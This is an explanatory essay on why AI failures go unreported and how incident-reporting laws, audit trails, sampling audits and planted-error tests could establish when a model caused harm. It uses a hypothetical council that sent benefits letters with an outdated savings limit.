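A declaration made before a failure can't show whether a model caused it, so someone has to report the failure afterward. Because few laws require such reports, researchers mostly rely on public collections of AI incidents, which contain a small and unrepresentative share of failures.

### Six filters between a failure and the public record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an incident must pass to reach a public database, but doesn't estimate how many incidents pass each one. The table uses invented pass rates, and each rate applies only to incidents that passed the previous filter.

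| Filter | What has to happen | Pass rate | Left from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | 50% | 5,000 |
| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | 20% | 1,000 |
| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | 50% | 500 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 10% | 50 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 50% | 25 |
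| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | 80% | 20 |

None of these rates is extreme, but only 20 of the 10,000 incidents (0.2%) are published. A law that made operators report every AI failure they had on record would raise the disclosure rate to 100% and the number of published cases to 200. It would not affect the 9,500 incidents that were never noticed, never connected with a model or never recorded.

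The hypothetical council's letter with the old savings limit might never be reported as a chatbot failure. The error could go undetected if no applicant questions it, the manager could attribute it to a clerical error, or the manager could know about the chatbot but not disclose its use.

The incidents that do get reported are also unusual. Mengesha and colleagues expect databases to over-represent sudden, dramatic harm to someone who speaks English and complains publicly, such as a chatbot's shocking reply that goes viral, and to miss slow, scattered harm. One of their examples of the latter is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, and nobody ever names the pattern. A wrong figure in a benefits letter is much closer to the credit-scoring example.

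### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026, it held 1,460 incidents drawn from 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of which came from 123 named people. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read, though some also search for cases. Human editors then decide what counts as an incident, which can include alleged harms and near misses.

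The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a more automated collection, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A news service supplies articles grouped by event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated news. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards at the time.

The larger total doesn't mean that the monitor covers six times as many events, because articles about the same event can become separate incidents if they are published more than four days apart, and some entries describe a general trend. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 entries from 2025 that matched their question about chatbots and self-harm in the United States. After they removed duplicates and trend stories, three individual cases remained.

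Both collections depend mainly on news coverage, so they can repeat its uncertainties. The OECD monitor's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* covers the disputed failures of Amazon's website. Its AI-generated summary gives inadequate review of AI-generated code as the cause. Amazon has said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code, and the public evidence doesn't settle the matter. A count of the monitor's entries would still include this one as an AI failure.

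### What companies tell their investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must tell investors about material risks, those a reasonable investor would consider important. Their filings are public, and false statements in them can lead to legal liability. The filings should therefore be a better source than news reports, at least for harms that cost the company money.

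Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested this by combining 9,001 incidents from three public databases with 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents and the filings' passages about AI into 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could check both whether the company had warned of that type of risk before the incident and whether it did so in its next filing.

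In half of these cases (950), the company disclosed the risk type neither before nor after the incident. In 845 it disclosed the type both times, in 99 only after, and in seven only before.

A match shows only that the company disclosed that type of risk. Suppose a company warns investors that its AI "may produce inaccurate information", and its chatbot then gives a customer a false refund policy. The incident counts as covered if the same warning appears in the next filing, even if the company doesn't mention the false refund policy. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%.

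The 1.7% figure covers only securities filings, so it leaves out companies that admitted a failure on their websites or to the people affected. But every incident in the study had already reached a public database, so the figure can't show how often companies report failures that nobody outside has discovered, which they have less reason to report.

Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of "system failures", which include false information, unreliable systems and security weaknesses. They did so for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The share of system failures with no matching disclosure fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26.

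This is less encouraging about wrong model output than it looks, because the group also includes car crashes. Tesla accounted for all 36 of the disclosed system failures in 2016–19. Some matches also occur because companies warn about many things. When Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, 54% of system failures still matched an earlier warning, compared with 62% in the real data.

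Broader warnings can become less informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that companies' cybersecurity warnings once helped predict later breaches. The link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose the risk whether or not they were especially exposed to it.

Companies that only used someone else's AI system had disclosed the risk type beforehand in 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for companies that supplied one. One possible reason is that companies using others' systems rely on general warnings about defective products, which may miss risks specific to AI.

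Most operators don't appear in these filings. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. Some operators, such as town councils, have no shareholders to report to. OpenAI had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet, but it was outside the sample because it was private.

### One hallucination and three reporting laws

Suppose a furniture importer in Rotterdam asks a general-purpose chatbot whether a type of plywood is exempt from an import duty. The chatbot's answer describes an exemption that doesn't exist. The importer signs a contract for a year's supply, and the unexpected duty costs it €3 million.

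Three laws require companies to report serious AI failures. The EU's AI Act imposes two separate reporting duties, and the California and New York laws impose one each.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Who receives it | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or critical infrastructure | National authorities or the EU's AI Office | 2 August 2026, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
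| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier (the most powerful) models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; an authority such as the police if lives are in danger | 1 January 2026 |
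| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Safety incidents of a similar kind | 72 hours | State government | January 2027 |

None of these laws would require the importer to report its loss, and the chatbot's provider would almost certainly not have to report it either.

Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, which include AI used in regulated products and AI intended for certain sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, law enforcement and access to essential services. It doesn't cover a general chatbot that answers a question about plywood.

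Article 73 also has little practical effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change its start date but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) noted that the European Commission had still not published its final guidance on Article 73.

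The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences: death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*). Lawyers could argue over whether a bad contract counts as harm to property.

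That argument would matter under Article 55, because the importer's chatbot may well run on a model with systemic risk. But the duty to report falls on the model's provider, which probably won't hear about the loss because the importer has no duty to tell it.

The American laws set a much higher threshold. In California, a company must report harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from dangers such as a model helping with a biological weapon. It must also report certain cases in which a model escapes control or someone gains unauthorised access to it. The importer's loss would not have to be reported there, because it is hundreds of times too small and of the wrong kind. New York's law has a similar focus.

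Even when a company reports a failure, the public may learn nothing. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither state requires public disclosure, and that EU reports go to different bodies, which aren't required to combine or publish them. They found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026.

Leaving the importer out is reasonable because it made its own choice, bore its own loss and can hire a customs adviser next time. The council's 140 applicants had no say and lost money they were entitled to. Systems that decide who gets public benefits count as high-risk, but the officer only asked a general chatbot for a rule, so Article 73 probably wouldn't cover the applicants' case even after 2027.

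Agarwal and Nene find the same problem in telecommunications. A network that slowly gets worse, or serves some customers worse than others, may never suffer a "serious and irreversible" disruption. They propose adding AI failures to the incident reports that telecoms regulators could require under existing law. This would suit many operators because they already know their regulator. It would help with unchecked model output only if operators had to report whether staff had used a model.

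### Confidential reports in aviation, and public ones

In December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Washington Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never got the warning. The council's neighbours are in a similar position to TWA's pilots if they use the same chatbot.

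The American aviation regulator, the FAA, responded by inviting pilots to report their mistakes. Many didn't want to confess to the body that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and meets other conditions. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Airlines must still report accidents to a separate board, which investigates them and publishes its findings.

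Voluntary reports can't reveal how common a problem is, but they can reveal that it exists even if few people file them. Suppose a faulty product affects n operators, and each independently reports it with probability r. The chance that the agency receives at least two reports, enough to suspect a pattern, is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ − nr(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹

If each operator affected by a fault independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least two reports is 72% when the fault affects 50 operators, but only about 2% when it affects five. Confidential reporting therefore works best for faults that many operators share, provided the reports name the product clearly enough for someone to connect them.

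A waiver also protects a pilot more than it would a benefits officer, because the FAA controls the penalty that pilots fear most. A benefits officer worries about their manager, and the council about claimants, voters and its insurer. An AI regulator could not easily bind any of them. Lawyers and doctors are closer to pilots because their professional bodies could offer a similar waiver.

Since 2021, the American road safety regulator has required certain companies to publicly report crashes involving automated driving. For vehicles that drive themselves, Mengesha and colleagues write that a company must report a crash if the automated system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash was serious enough, for example because an airbag opened. The regulator's data included 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The increase doesn't show that the cars became more dangerous, because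 they also drove many more miles.

The rule avoids the argument over attribution, since a company must report the crash whether or not it thinks the software was at fault. Under a similar rule for language models, Amazon would have had to report its December interruption whether it called the cause "user error" or "AI error". But automated driving is still rare, while office workers use models for all kinds of tasks. If every failure that followed the use of a model required a report, the regulator would receive many reports of failures unrelated to the model.

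Public reporting can also change behavior directly. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of American mines, where injuries fell after owners had to include safety records in their financial filings. The records were already public elsewhere, so the drop seems to have come from showing them to investors.

A confidential report from the council could warn neighbouring councils, but the 140 applicants would still not know why they had been refused. A public report could tell them, but the council would have more reason to avoid finding out the cause, because it could be harmed by admitting it. Regulators can use both kinds of report, as aviation does. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine safety-critical industries and treats anonymity, near misses, mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate design choices.

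### CSET's proposal for mandatory reports

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes a system with three reporting channels for the United States. Organisations would have to report certain incidents, individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, and journalists, watchdogs and members of the public could submit cases themselves.

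In *AI Incidents*, a follow-up from January 2025, Dixon and Frase say a mandatory report should cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data about the system, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. They also recommend an independent agency to investigate facts that are not apparent when the report comes in.

In such a report, the council might name the chatbot and its version, quote the outdated savings limit it gave, and state that 140 applicants were wrongly refused and that nobody had checked the limit against the regulations. If another council reported the same limit from the same product, an official could see that one officer's carelessness was not the only cause.

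The public channel would let an applicant report the letter without waiting for the council. If the applicant didn't know that a chatbot was involved, the investigators could help trace the letter to it. Neither would help if all 140 people believed the letter. Dixon and Frase deliberately kept their list general, so lawmakers would still have to decide how serious a failure must be before an organisation has to report it.

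### Cost, trivial reports and immunity

The threshold matters because an agency can easily receive more reports than it can use. Suppose its staff can investigate 500 a year and choose them at random. With a high threshold, the agency receives 1,000 reports, 200 of which reveal a fault that threatens other people, and its staff find 100 of those. With a low threshold, it receives 50,000 reports, 1,000 of which reveal such a fault, but its staff find only ten.

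A standard form would help an agency decide which reports to investigate first. It could group them by product and error, then start with errors that recur or affect many people. A report that seems trivial alone may matter when 30 others describe the same error. But this works only if operators fill in the form carefully, and a busy office may treat it as a formality.

Reporting also takes operators time, especially when an agent carried out the work. For *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) asked 23 experts what a report on a security failure involving an agent should contain. The experts' list includes the tools the agent used, what it stored in its memory and how much freedom it had. They also warned that reports could leak sensitive data and that attackers might target the reporting system itself.

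Although these burdens are a good reason not to make a small shop report every bad answer, they hardly justify exempting a council from reporting an error that affected 140 people. The council already has to identify the applicants and recalculate their payments, so a short report adds little work. A law could set the threshold by how many people outside the organisation a failure harmed and how badly, and allow a brief first report. The EU already allows incomplete first reports under Article 73, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* (2025) explains.

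The objection about immunity is harder to answer. If an operator can escape punishment by reporting its mistakes, it has less reason to prevent them. A company could skip every check and rely on prompt reports to avoid punishment.

Aviation regulators limit this problem by refusing the waiver to people who broke the rules deliberately or committed another violation in the previous five years. An AI regulator could similarly refuse it to an operator that had ignored an earlier warning about the same product. The EU offers providers of systemic-risk models much less protection. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This gives providers some reassurance but doesn't waive any penalty.

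Immunity from a regulator's fine also needn't affect what the operator owes the people it harmed. The council could report the chatbot's error without risking a fine and still have to pay all 140 applicants their arrears. The council would then still have some reason to check its letters, but also a reason to stay silent, since the arrears may cost far more than any fine.

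## Records and audits that can establish the cause

An incident report can name a model as the cause only if someone has established that it was, which requires a record of how the operator's staff produced the faulty work. Someone also has to look for errors that nobody has complained about.

### What an audit trail should contain

A usable audit trail records the request, the model version, the sources the model retrieved, its output, any later edits, the person who approved the result, and the check that person made. The operator has to store these at the time. Repeating the request later is a poor substitute, because the model's output is partly random and the provider may have replaced the model since.

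If the hypothetical council whose benefits officer copied an out-of-date savings limit into a standard letter had kept a full audit trail, a manager could have searched it for "£6,000" after an applicant won an appeal in November.

| Entry | What the manager finds | What the manager couldn't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| Request | On 10 March the officer asked for the eligibility rules without giving a year | Whether the question invited an old answer |
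| Model version | One that the provider withdrew in June | Whether a test in November would use the same model |
| Retrieved sources | One archived council page, two years old | Whether the model repeated an old page, misread a current one or invented the figure |
| Output | £6,000, with a note that limits often change in April | Whether the officer mistyped a correct answer |
| Later edits | The officer deleted the note about April | Whether the model had given any warning |
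| Approver | A team leader, at 4:52 p.m. | Whom to ask |
| Check | Blank | Whether the team leader used an old leaflet or nothing at all |

The manager can now search for other replies that drew on the archived page, and finds an expired limit in a letter about heating grants. Without the trail, the manager might have asked the chatbot the officer's question in November, got the correct £10,000 from the newer version, and concluded that the officer had made a typing mistake.

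Even a full audit trail records only what happened, so it can't show whether the error would have occurred without the archived page. To test this, the manager could repeat the request several times with the page and several times without it. But that requires the old version of the model, which the provider has withdrawn, so the stored output may be the best evidence left.

Agents need longer records, because the mistake may come many steps before the harm. Pustozerova and colleagues, who study attacks on agents, want operators to record what an agent read from and wrote to its memory and which tasks it passed to other agents. These records would also make ordinary mistakes easier to trace. The researchers warn that clocks on different machines may disagree, which can make the order of steps hard to establish. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, a response to Amazon's disputed outages, also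 recommends audit trails and a way to undo an agent's actions.

### What a click on "approve" records

Suppose the council's software won't send a letter until a team leader clicks "approve". Team leaders click whether or not they have checked the letter, so the click is not evidence of a check. It records only who was responsible for the letter and when they approved it.

The timing of approvals can sometimes show that no check took place. A team leader who approves 60 letters in five minutes has spent an average of five seconds on each, which is not enough time to look anything up. But four minutes on one letter is weak evidence of a check, since the team leader may have been on the phone.

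A better record contains something the reviewer could get only by checking. For example, the software could hide the letter's savings limit and ask the team leader to enter the limit from the current regulations, with the paragraph number. If the two figures differ, the letter doesn't go out. The team leader could still copy the figure from an old letter, but that takes more effort than clicking a button and leaves a false statement that an auditor can check.

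The privacy professionals' association IAPP warns in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that operators often offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It asks instead for a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, the events that should make them step in, a route for escalating problems, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. These are much better evidence than a chart, but an operator could have all five and still not know what the reviewer compared, or with what.

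### The AI Act's log-keeping duties

The EU's AI Act will require logs only for high-risk systems. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for operators. These duties start with the rest of the high-risk rules, in December 2027 for systems used for sensitive purposes and August 2028 for regulated products.

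Some systems will be exempt from the logging requirement for longer. The European Union explained in its July 2026 amendments that the exemption for older systems covers a whole type and model, not just the units already sold. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in 2029 that needs no logs under the Act, if the provider first sold the same design in mid-2027 and hasn't changed it significantly.

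The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage. Those logs must include the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Logs for other high-risk systems must record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system. An operator could argue that recording times and error codes meets this requirement, even without the text of any answer. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the rules don't specify fields for an agent's use of tools, its memory or the work it delegates.

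Six months may also be too short. The council's officer asked the chatbot on 10 March, so a log kept for the minimum period would be deleted on 10 September. The council was still sending the wrong letter in July, and the applicant didn't win the appeal until November.

The list of sensitive purposes in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* leaves out most of the work in which people have found model errors. It covers AI that helps a judge research or apply the law, but not a lawyer's research for a client. It doesn't mention consultants' reports or software development. It covers AI intended to decide who qualifies for public benefits, but probably not the general chatbot that the council's officer used.

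Even within the listed areas, many uses aren't classed as high-risk. In *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, the European Commission classes a system that drafts judgments as high-risk, but not one that transcribes court hearings, although it accepts that mistakes in a transcript may affect people's fundamental rights. A chatbot that tells the public about court deadlines isn't high-risk either. In its policing examples, the Commission exempts a system that sorts convictions and probation reports into a case file for an officer, because this is only preparatory work.

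Preparatory work can still introduce serious errors, such as the nonexistent football match that West Midlands Police cited. Even operators outside the high-risk rules may have to keep records under a contract, as Australian consultants now do when an agency lets them use AI.

### How many outputs to audit

A trail helps once someone has found an error. Auditors can find errors that nobody has complained about by checking a random sample of finished work. If a share r of outputs is wrong and the auditors recognise every error they see, the chance that n random samples contain at least one error is

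1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose the council sent 7,000 letters in the four months when it wrongly refused 140 people, an error rate of 2%. A random sample of 150 letters would have had a 95% chance of including at least one wrong refusal (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰). By checking such a sample, the council could have found the faulty template without waiting for an appeal.

On average the sample would contain only three of the 140 letters, so the auditors next need to find the rest. The trail makes this much easier, because the manager can look for every letter based on the same template. Without it, the council might correct three letters and report that it had dealt with the problem.

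Auditors need far larger samples to find rare errors. If only one letter in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 150 letters has a 14% chance of including an error, and the auditors would need about 3,000 letters for a 95% chance. If they find no errors in 150 letters, they can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 2%, but not that it is zero.

The sample also has to be random. If managers choose the files, they may pick tidy ones. If the auditors take 150 letters from a single afternoon, they may see only one template and miss a fault that affects every letter based on a different template.

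### When the auditors miss errors too

Auditors overlook errors for many of the same reasons as everyone else. If they recognise each error with probability s, the chance of finding at least one falls to

1 − (1 − rs)ⁿ

In the simulation with AI-drafted messages to patients, doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts. Auditors who missed the same share would have a 63% chance, instead of 95%, of finding an error in the council's 150 letters. They would need to check about 450 letters to get back to 95%.

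The formula assumes that the auditors might catch any given error. If they compare each letter with the council's template, they will never find the wrong savings limit, because every letter matches. In that case s is zero for this error and a larger sample won't help. To find the error, they have to compare the letters with the regulations.

Auditors can also report errors that don't exist. If they wrongly flag 2% of correct letters, a sample of 150 will produce about three false alarms, as many as the real errors it contains. A second person should confirm each finding before the council rewrites anything.

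### Planting errors to see who notices

An operator can measure s by adding documents with known mistakes to the reviewers' normal work and counting how many mistakes they catch. Airport security services do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags.

Suppose the council plants 40 faulty letters in a month and its reviewers catch 12, or 30%. In the same month they find 21 real errors among 3,000 letters. If they catch real errors at the same rate, there were about 70 real errors, and about 49 went out undetected. This estimate is rough because only 40 faulty letters were planted. The reviewers' true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%, which would mean they missed between about 25 and 95 errors.

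The planted errors need to resemble the ones that occur in real letters. Reviewers will catch a savings limit of £6 million more often than last year's limit, so the council should copy mistakes it has found in real letters. It also needs a reliable way to remove the planted letters before they reach an applicant. Reviewers who know about the test may look more carefully while it lasts, and the result would then overstate how many errors they catch during the rest of the year.

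That extra care can be useful if the council never stops testing entirely. Planted errors also give reviewers quick feedback, which may have helped people reject wrong answers in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment. The council would do better to show reviewers what they missed than to punish them for it, because reviewers who fear the test have a reason to tell one another which letters are fake.

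### Who may look

An auditor needs access to the evidence and no strong interest in a particular result. It is hard to get both.

| Auditor | Access | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | Can usually see the logs and talk to staff | Works for the operator and may depend on the managers under review |
| Contracted auditor | Sees what the contract allows | Wants the operator to hire it again |
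| Independent auditor, such as a regulator or public audit office | Sees what the law lets it demand | Doesn't depend on the operator for income, but may have too little time or money to look closely |
| Outside reader | Sees only published work | May want publicity, customers or a good story |

An internal auditor is often the best person to find a cause, because they know which template feeds which letter. But if they report to the head of benefits, the head can decide to take the matter no further. Reporting to a committee of councillors instead would reduce this risk without reducing the auditor's access.

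Operators can also commission several audits and publish only the most favorable, without disclosing the others. Suppose each audit has a 60% chance of revealing a serious weakness. A single audit then has a 40% chance of a clean result, but the chance that at least one of three independent audits is clean is 78% (1 − 0.6³). Readers should therefore ask whether the operator announced the audit beforehand, and whether the auditor or the operator picked the sample.

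### What outsiders could find in a KPMG paper

In June 2026 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG withdrew a paper on the benefits of AI that it had published the year before. An investigation had found the paper full of AI hallucinations, according to *A report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI* (Moon, 2026). The company GPTZero warned that hallucinated citations were on the rise, according to *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of* (Hale, 2026).

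GPTZero sells tools for detecting AI-generated text, so it gains customers when people worry about this problem. Its claim of a rising trend calls for caution because it depends on what the company chose to examine. This conflict of interest matters less for an individual citation, because anyone can look up whether the source exists. A claim that a model wrote a particular paragraph is harder to test, since the reader has to trust the detector.

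Outsiders could find these errors only because KPMG had published the paper. They can't see a consultant's private advice to a client or a council's letter to an applicant. Even when a paper is published, outsiders can't tell from an invented source which tool produced it, who accepted it, or whether the firm's reviewers opened any of the references. KPMG would need its own records to answer those questions, and those records might be gone. The paper had been public for more than five months when the news broke, and by then a log that keeps entries for six months would have held nothing from before mid-December 2025.

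### Evidence under the Product Liability Directive

Someone who has been harmed can sometimes ask a court to order the disclosure of records. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to write it into national law, according to Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

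The directive treats software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, as a product and AI providers as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. A warning doesn't make a defective product safe, so a notice that the model can make mistakes may not protect its provider. Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse, which can include a user's lapse of concentration.

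Suppose an AI scribe writes ten times the intended dose in a patient's notes, the doctor approves the notes without reading them, and the patient ends up in hospital. If she sues the scribe's provider, she must prove that the scribe was defective, that she was harmed, and that the defect caused the harm, but the directive helps her in several ways.

Once she has enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. It can require the provider to present technical evidence in a form she can understand. If the provider doesn't comply, the court must presume that the scribe was defective. It must also presume a defect if the scribe didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, including a requirement to have logging equipment. If such a defect typically causes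 this kind of harm, the court must presume that it did so here.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even with the documents, the patient need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The provider can try to rebut any of these presumptions, but it can't reduce what it owes her by pointing out that the doctor should have read the notes.

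The provider might still argue that the wrong dose is information, which the directive doesn't count as a product. That exclusion clearly covers the contents of an e-book, but it is less clear whether courts will apply it to a false sentence that software generated for one patient. Their answer could decide many claims about language models.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data. It excludes property that people use only for work and data that they use even partly for work. It also doesn't cover purely financial loss. The council's 140 applicants lost only benefits, so they would have no claim under it, and neither would an airline passenger who paid too much for a ticket. They would have to rely on other law, without these presumptions.

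The directive is also aimed at manufacturers, so an operator that uses someone else's model usually isn't liable under it. An operator can be liable if it puts its own name on the product and so presents itself as the manufacturer, as a company might with a customer service chatbot. If the hospital hasn't done this, the patient may struggle to get its record of who approved the notes, because the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

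### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Audit trails can create privacy risks. The log of an AI scribe contains medical conversations, and the log of a benefits chatbot may contain details of applicants' savings and disabilities. If logs are kept in one central store, a thief who gets into it could take them all. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is subject to data protection law, which may require an operator to delete some material sooner.

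An operator can reduce this risk by keeping some entries longer than others. It could delete the full conversation after a year but keep the model version, the source and the record of the check for as long as someone can appeal. It could also let staff open the full conversation only when investigating a particular failure. Both measures have a drawback, because the manager may later need a sentence from the conversation that seemed irrelevant at the time.

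Staff have privacy interests as well. An audit trail records how quickly each person works and every question they ask, including the foolish ones. If managers use it to rank employees, some will ask a chatbot on their own phones instead. The trail will then lack the exchanges they wanted to hide, so an empty log doesn't prove that nobody used a model.

A record can be used in court even if it contains trade secrets. Under the directive, a court can limit access to documents and hearings to a small number of people or release only redacted versions. A provider can therefore show a court its hidden instructions without revealing them to competitors.

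The main burden is staff time. Software can store the request, sources and output automatically, but someone has to write down the check. At 30 seconds a letter, that takes about 83 hours for every 10,000 letters. Auditing 150 letters at ten minutes each takes 25 hours. This is modest for a council whose letters decide whether people receive an income, but excessive for an office that uses a model to tidy up meeting notes. Requiring a written check only for the facts that decide a case would save time and make staff less likely to fill in the form without thinking.

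### The incentive to keep fewer records

Records can clear an operator, for example by showing that the model gave the right figure and a supplier changed it later. They can also prove that nobody checked the output. An operator that expects its records to show mostly missing checks has a reason to keep as few as the law allows.

The Product Liability Directive only partly removes this incentive. A court can order a provider to disclose only evidence it still has. If the provider routinely deletes its logs after 30 days, it may have nothing to withhold by the time a patient sues, and the presumption of a defect for refusing to disclose may not apply. The patient could still argue that proof had become excessively difficult, but she would have to show that a defect was likely, and the logs would have been the most useful evidence.

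The presumption about missing logging equipment closes more of this gap, but only where the law requires the equipment, which it doesn't for most uses of language models. Legislators could extend it by requiring a basic audit trail whenever a model helps to produce a decision about someone's health, income or legal rights, and by presuming that nobody checked the output if the operator can't produce the trail. Operators would need a chance to prove the check in another way, because otherwise some careful ones would lose cases when a hard drive failed.

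Such a duty would also affect operators that never go to court. In Dye's model of disclosure, silence looks worse when outsiders think the operator probably knows the cause. A council that must keep an audit trail can't easily tell an applicant that it doesn't know where a figure came from.
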